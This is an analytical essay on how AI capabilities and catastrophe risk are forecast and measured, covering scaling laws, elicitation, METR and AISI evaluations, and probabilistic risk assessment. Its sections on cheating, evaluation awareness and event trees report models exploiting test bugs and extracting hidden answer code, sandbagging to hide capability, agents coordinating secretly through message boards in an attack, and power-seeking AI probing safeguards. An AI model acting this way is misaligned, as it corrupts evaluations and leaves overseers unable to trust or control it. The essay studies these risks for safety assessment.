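Comparing figures between companies is difficult because log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. A model whose tokenizer (the program that divides the text) cuts the file into 250 tokens scores 0.80, while one whose tokenizer cuts it into 200 scores 1.00. OpenAI itself changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, and the new tokenizer cuts the code into fewer tokens, the figures make the later models look worse at prediction than they are.

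Microsoft has published one figure that allows a comparison. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text with the same tokenizer. That is close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggests that other companies may have to report loss per byte of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. In the example above, both models would have a loss of 0.2 per character. But companies would still need a shared text, and he calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text a special case.

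The choice of text affects the figures too. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the published figures because they were trained on so little code that their skill at predicting it is a poor guide to their general abilities. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its test text is small, so a few unusual files could noticeably shift the average. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the long flat stretch and steep recent fall in OpenAI's graph are an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

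Nobody knows how low the loss on this text could go. The constant *e* in the scaling law is an uncertain estimate of this floor for one kind of text. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 to data they had reconstructed from DeepMind's charts, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove 38% of the loss that a model could still avoid if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equal falls in loss won't correspond to equal gains in capability, and a forecaster can't tell how large the next leap will be without knowing the floor.

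### The dispute over emergent capabilities

The idea that capabilities appear suddenly predates OpenAI's figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, versions of GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply.

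Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If only exact matches count and the correct sum is 48,213, an answer of 48,214 scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only for an exact match.

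Both papers can be right, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

| Success rate at each step | Success rate at the 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
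| 99.9% | 95.1% |

The model's success rate on each step rises steadily from 90% to 99%, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Meanwhile, the model goes from almost always failing the whole task to completing it more often than not, which Wei and colleagues would call emergence. The success rate on the whole task usually matters most for estimating risk, because an intruder who passes 49 of a bank's 50 security checks can still be stopped by the last one.

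Someone who knew about the 50 steps could have predicted the jump by measuring the success rate at each step. But a small error in the estimate for each step causes a large error in the forecast for the whole task. If the forecaster expects 98% at each step and the true figure is 99%, the predicted success rate for the task is 36% and the actual one is 61%. The forecaster also has to know the number of steps, since a model with 99% success at each step will complete a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Real agents can also go back and correct their mistakes. If the model with 90% success at each step learned to correct half of its errors, its success rate on the 50-step task would rise from 0.5% to 7.7%, even though its first attempts at each step were no better.

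Testers can also miss a capability that a model already has. At the table's 90% success rate per step, a tester who tried the task 100 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model could not do it. An attacker who could make a thousand attempts undetected would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Predicting the score on a known task

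Developers care about particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs, and researchers have tried to forecast scores on these "downstream" tasks directly. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes an early success, in which the company predicted the model's pass rate on part of a standard set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

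*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks to see how often such forecasts work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 39% of the tasks. On the others, it stayed flat, fluctuated, rose suddenly or got worse as models grew. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely.

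Part of the difficulty is that forecasters have to choose the shape of the curve in advance. A common choice is the logistic curve:

score = *c* + *r*/(1 + exp(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *L* is the loss, *c* is the score from guessing, *r* is the most a model can gain over guessing, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. *L*₀ is the loss at which the gain over guessing is half of *r*. On a test with four options per question, *c* is 25%. If every small model scores about 25%, the forecaster knows only that none of them has come close to *L*₀. A curve that starts to rise with the next model fits those scores as well as one that starts to rise ten models later.

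In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately logistic curves predict task scores, using 66 tasks and models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave the logistic method each model's true later loss instead of a forecast, but its predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The errors were about four times as large for model families not used to fit the curves as for new runs of familiar models.

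Hu and colleagues then tried a method that doesn't assume a particular curve. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on records of earlier training runs. NeuNeu receives a model's scores from the first 20% of its training, together with the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points. When predicting which of two planned models would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time.

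They suggest that NeuNeu does better partly because averaging loses useful information. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% ten times in a row, for a log-perplexity of 0.69. A second model that gives the correct token 90% nine times and 0.25% the tenth time has the same log-perplexity. If the tenth token decides whether a program runs, the first model has an even chance of writing it correctly and the second will almost always fail.

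The results support this explanation. Hu and colleagues also built two versions of their network, one given only a model's past scores and one also given the model's average token probability. On eight of the ten tasks or groups of tasks for which they give separate results, the version without the average made smaller errors. This is evidence against forecasting capabilities from a single loss figure. However, the models were far smaller than OpenAI's, and an average may be more informative over the much wider range of models that Pachocki compares.

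The scores also varied little, which makes an error of two points less impressive. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, NeuNeu was off by 5.3 points, while predicting the average score from the earlier models would have been off by 7.0. The method needs the first fifth of a training run, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, though it can help them decide whether to continue.

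In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six tests from about 7,000 versions of models with published weights. These were finished models, so the scores include the effects of post-training. For each amount of pre-training computation, which a developer knows before training, they estimated the score that 98% of the models would not exceed. With 10²⁴ operations, for example, this was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

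The researchers tested whether these boundaries last by fitting them to models released up to a certain date and checking them against models from the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many of the new models scored above the boundary, and it kept moving up. An early boundary, taken as the most that a given amount of computation could achieve, would soon have been too low for mathematics but roughly right for tests that depend more on knowledge.

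Zhang and colleagues drew the boundary so that 2% of models would exceed it, so even a boundary that holds is not an upper limit. They warn that a new kind of training method could raise it without any extra computation. In these checks they also considered only amounts of computation that their earlier models had already covered. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model several times larger than any before it, the case where a forecast would be most useful for safety.

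*DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) examined whether small models could predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. On several tests, small models trained with 0.01% of the larger model's computation identified the better dataset more than 80% of the time, provided that researchers compared the probability each model gave to the correct answers. This "proxy metric" can improve while a model still gets nearly every question wrong. However, predicting which dataset will produce the better model is much easier than predicting what either model will be able to do.

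In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues studied tasks in which a model has to write out a solution. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. A larger *k* reveals rare successes, as in the 50-step example. They forecast the results of the model trained with the most computation from those of models trained with less. The forecasts used either the amount of computation, the numbers of parameters and tokens, or the probability that the models trained with less computation gave to a correct solution written in advance. All three methods worked about equally well.

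### Capabilities that nobody has named

All of these methods need a task chosen in advance and a way to mark the answers. Most also need weaker models whose performance on the task shows a trend, and a training method that changes little as models grow. A developer can meet these conditions for school mathematics. But suppose a future model could work out a factory's production schedule from the noise of its machines. Nobody has written a test for this, so a forecaster would have no scores to plot, even with perfect knowledge of the model's loss.

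NeuNeu can make predictions for tasks outside its training data, and Hu and colleagues tested it on 13 of them. But people had already written these tasks, and NeuNeu still needed the model's early scores on each one. Testing models on thousands of tasks instead of 66 would catch more capabilities before they became strong. It would still miss any that nobody had thought to test, and the margin of error would not account for them, because it covers only the tasks on the list. Similarly, the assessor calculated the robot's power without knowing about the door behind the bookcase.

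A forecast of loss can be useful without a forecast of capabilities. If OpenAI predicts from its scaling laws that a planned model will reach a loss of 0.69, the company knows before training that the model will be well outside the range it has experience with. That is a good reason to build stronger containment and set aside more time for testing, although the forecast gives testers little idea of what to look for.

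## Measuring capabilities after a model is trained

Once developers have trained a model, they can test it on tasks. A genuine success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure seldom shows that it can't do the task. It might succeed with better tools or another attempt, and it may have failed on purpose so that developers would underestimate it. If the model passes even the hardest task in a test, developers don't learn how much more it can do.

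Each of these problems has an equivalent in AI testing. Giving the model more attempts, the obvious remedy, corrects only one of them.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, further training and computing time to bring out what a trained model can do. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between what one team of testers brings out and what someone else could.

Scores for the same model can differ widely. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model scores well by finishing levels in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

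The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories to fit in the model's context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
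|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that scored 98% with the Provider Adapter harness at the same effort. Spending more money would not have closed the gap, since the best Standard run cost about $26,000, more than any Provider Adapter run.

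OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

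ARC Prize sensibly uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Someone estimating what a model could do for a skilled user needs the higher score, because that user can choose any harness. Even a score of 99.9% does not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, because the test leaves almost no room to score higher.

Computing time has a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks and allows up to 100 million tokens in the longest ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports in April 2026 that the performance of Anthropic's model was still rising with more tokens at that limit. AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget, so a failure at 100 million tokens is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with a billion.

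### How many failures are enough

A model that fails ten times may still succeed on the eleventh attempt. If its chance of success at each attempt is *p*, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failures, this is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. For a hundred failures it is 3%, and for a thousand it is 0.3%. Even 3% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying.

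AISI's results show that ten attempts give only a rough measure of a model's capability. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) succeeded in 6 of 10.

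An increase from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 is weak evidence that the newer version of the model is better, let alone twice as good. The first result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the second with anything from 26% to 88%. If we divided the nine successes and eleven failures at random between the two versions, ten to each, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

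A second test gives better evidence of improvement. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on a network that includes industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned in April that the earlier failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. Anyone who had treated the April result as an upper limit would have been wrong by May, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

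### When the tasks are too short

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, using the time a skilled person needs as the measure of length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A curve of this kind is

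success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 16 hours does not necessarily work for 16 hours, since agents usually finish faster than people.

To estimate *h* accurately, testers need tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five take 16 hours or more. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and *b* is 1. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should complete 2.5 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 40 hours should complete 3.6. Testers can't reliably tell these two models apart with only five tasks.

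Running a task several times adds limited information because the outcomes tend to repeat. METR runs each task six times. On tasks of roughly two hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty runs spread over five tasks therefore provide much less information than one run on each of thirty tasks.

The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The true horizon could also be shorter than 16 hours, since the interval starts well below that.

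AISI had the same difficulty with its shorter cybersecurity tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. This limit makes it underestimate their time horizons, but without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon at all.

### When the model cheats

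METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated. In the evaluation METR (2026) published in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

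| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

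When a model cheats on a test by finding and exploiting a flaw in its environment, it shows a capability that is important for gaining power. An employer who wants working software should still count the attempt as a failure, but someone deciding how securely to contain the model shouldn't treat it as evidence of weakness.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. That was a reasonable judgement, but a trend is unreliable for assessing the first model that departs from it. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded that trend.

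### A survey in place of a test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The assessor then has to write a harder test or find other evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research and development in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was "very low". But the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

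The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box. METR points out that the true figure could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it notes that people may give more reassuring answers in conversation and that Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers. The survey was also titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began with a note to staff that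 it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out.

METR also objected to the question itself. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. This record of public use is good evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. METR (2026) likewise says, in a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment, that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use.

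### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have identified which was the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing.

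Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often this occurred.

A model that recognises a test may "sandbag", meaning perform worse than it otherwise would. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Recognising a test does not in itself lower the score, and a pupil who knows she is sitting an exam may try harder.

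Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes a failed test much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is 50% likely to have some capability, and that without sandbagging, a model with the capability would fail a single test 10% of the time by bad luck. A model without it always fails. After one failure, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to 9%, and after ten it is practically zero.

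Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the capability would deliberately fail every time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the capability is 22%. After ten failures it is still about 17%, and further runs will not lower it because they can't rule out deliberate failure. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the chance of deliberate failure for any real model. But an assessor who treats a failed test as evidence that a model lacks the capability is assuming that this chance is small.

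Anthropic states this assumption in its *Risk Report*, which says that Claude Opus 4.6 is not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. The support for this claim includes experience with earlier models and attempts to examine the model's internal workings. But part of the case rests on the model's limited performance at complex tasks, which sandbagging could produce.

METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected the cheating and shared incidents with METR, so it would probably have detected more serious tendencies too. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

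In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints. This is an opinion, not a measurement, and it is mainly about what models are inclined to do. What they are able to do is easier to test, because testers can train a model on a task and see whether it improves.

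### Capabilities that nobody tests for

A model may have a capability that none of its tests cover. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of two minutes or two weeks in another kind of work.

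Sometimes testers know about a capability but can't measure it directly. Bengio and colleagues note that some tests of dangerous capabilities would require prompting the model to do dangerous tasks, such as those involved in developing weapons. Testers use safer substitutes instead, and have to judge how closely these resemble the dangerous tasks.

"Red-teaming" partly addresses the problem of coverage. A group of people or automated systems acts as an adversary and searches for weaknesses, changing its approach based on what it finds, so it can discover things that a fixed list of tasks would miss. But Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. They warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. The *Personal Statement* similarly says of recent attacks by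 swarms of AI agents that even someone who knew every mistake the developers had made would not have predicted how the agents would misbehave.

### What better testing adds

Testers can reduce most of these problems. METR first tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, then measures the model on a separate, larger set. Testers can also raise the computing budget in stages. If performance stops improving as the budget grows from 10 million tokens to 100 million, the result is more likely to be near the model's limit with that harness. Claude Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's attack simulations had not levelled off.

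Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that prompting does not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide what they could do, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which abilities were hidden and had correct examples to train on. Such examples would be hard to find for a task that no person can do.

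Testers also need to distinguish refusal from inability, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the finished one, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

Outside evaluators can find faults that a developer has overlooked or has little reason to look for, as METR did with the staff survey. But their access is often short. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks in what it called a preliminary evaluation. A full time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it could have used up the whole period.

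Evaluators may also lack full control over what they publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. In METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, but METR says that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability either.

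Retesting helps because the model, the harness and the available computing time all change. AISI's experience with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that developers should repeat important tests for each substantially new checkpoint, even if the model keeps its name.

### When a test can support a claim of inability

Some failed tests are good evidence of inability, especially when the model fails by a wide margin. AISI recalls that two years before Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete cybersecurity tasks meant for beginners. A tester at the time could have been confident that none of them would take over a company's network unaided, because a model that can't do the individual steps can't carry out the whole attack. Only an enormous improvement from better prompts would have changed that conclusion. METR similarly says in its review of Anthropic that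 simple test results could be enough if a model is very incapable.

Testers also have to state the conditions under which the claim holds. "This model cannot attack a company's network" is too broad for any test to establish. If the model failed in all of a hundred attempts, a tester could say that this version, with this harness and 100 million tokens, probably completes this particular simulation less than 3% of the time. The claim would be stronger if the testers had also fine-tuned the model on similar attacks, and if the model had failed at an identifiable step that every route requires.

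This evidence of inability is easiest to get for weak models. As a model improves, it passes the easy tests, and its failures on the hard ones become narrower and more dependent on the harness, the budget and luck. The developer therefore loses its best argument for inability just as the model approaches the level where it might need stronger safeguards.

### The evaluation gap

Test scores can overstate as well as understate what a model will achieve. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world. One cause is that many tests don't measure the capability they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work without the list of options.

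Models with the same score can also behave very differently in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on tests as more reliable models. In another study, models that scored well still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers during more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

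Software tests favour AI because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

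Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on test results imply, and that the gap is growing. This is important evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job that an AI could take over from an employee. It doesn't set an upper limit on what the models can do, though, because records of everyday use reflect staff's usual tools and habits, and someone with more time or a better harness might get more out of the models.

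The same test can overstate a model's abilities in some ways and understate them in others. The network in "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so its successes probably overstate how well it would do against a well-guarded company. But the model is limited to 100 million tokens, so the results probably understate what it could do with more. AISI plans to add defenders to its simulations, which should reduce the first error but not the second.

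## Calculating a probability of catastrophe

A company may know that its model completed six out of ten attacks on a simulated network without knowing how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. To calculate that probability, an analyst has to describe the stages that could lead to a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers developed the standard method in the 1970s to estimate the risk of a kind of accident that had not yet happened in a commercial American reactor.

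### How engineers estimated the risk of a meltdown

By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting their fuel. This record was too short to show whether to expect a meltdown every thousand reactor-years or every million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the probability of a meltdown from things engineers did have data on, such as how often pumps fail and operators make mistakes. The Commission describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

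The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in every 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a power supply that both of them need. Each pump fails to start 5% of the time, and the power supply fails 0.75% of the time. Both pumps fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the fault tree gives a probability of about 1% that cooling fails. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, the event tree gives the probability of a large release as 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per reactor-year.

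Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 assumes that the pumps fail independently. If every failure came from a mechanic fitting the same faulty part to both pumps, the pumps would fail together 5% of the time, and a large release would be nearly six times as likely. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the worst accident they considered, which would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, the figure was about one in a billion.

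These totals cover only the accidents on the team's list. The team had good reasons to think the list was nearly complete. They had identified every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, they knew that a large release required the fuel to melt, and they understood the physics of how it could melt. They still conceded that they had no way to prove they had considered every sequence of events that mattered.

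The Commission's historian Thomas Wellock writes, in an article also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, that critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that the Commission appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and criticised the executive summary for ignoring how uncertain the probabilities were. The Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It began with a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators, much as the study had suggested a meltdown might, and official interest in the method revived.

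The accident supported the study's list of causes better than its probability estimate. About 50 reactors were running in 1975, so the three and a half years before the accident add up to at least 175 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one in that time was about 1%. Anyone who had thought one in 2,000 equally plausible should have favoured it by nearly ten to one after the accident, though one accident doesn't prove that the study's estimate was too low.

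### An event tree for an AI system

An event tree for an AI agent gaining power that nobody meant to give it might start with a mistake that leaves the agent's sandbox connected to the internet. The next branches would be whether the agent uses the connection, whether it obtains computing power elsewhere, whether anyone notices, and whether people can still stop it. A developer could estimate how often the first mistake happens by checking a few thousand sandboxes. Nobody has failure rates for the later branches, because they depend on how much a system of that capability could achieve.

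The tree would also be incomplete in a way that the reactor team's wasn't. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, but no single event is required for gaining power. An agent might gain it through money, hacking, persuasion or a route the analyst hasn't imagined. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output, so an analyst might not notice that a branch had already failed.

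A further difficulty is that an AI seeking power could search for weaknesses in the safeguards against it, while a faulty pump does not search for the weakest part of a reactor. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. Suppose a building has ten doors, each with an independent 1% chance of being unlocked. Someone who tries one door at random gets in 1% of the time, while someone who tries all ten gets in nearly 10% of the time, even though the locks are equally reliable in both cases.

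Agents can also make failures dependent on one another. An essay in Breakthrough Journal describes how OpenAI's agents communicated secretly through message boards in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An analyst who had treated each agent as a separate risk and multiplied the probabilities would have wrongly assumed independence, as the engineer did with the two pumps.

Researchers have started to adapt the engineers' method to AI, but the best-known calculation uses a much simpler structure, a single chain of six steps.

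### Carlsmith's six steps

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely it is that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

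Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column multiplies them together as the chain gets longer.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
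| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result as about 5%, but his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he put low and high figures into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps.

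Steps 4 and 5 depend most on how much power a system could gain. Changing only these two is enough to produce almost any answer. With 10% for step 4 and 5% for step 5, the total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00099

or about 0.1%. With 95% for both, it is about 18%, or 180 times as much. The first pair might suit someone who thinks that banks, courts and network defenders would stop almost any misbehaving system. The second might suit someone who thinks that a system better than people at strategy would usually find a way round them.

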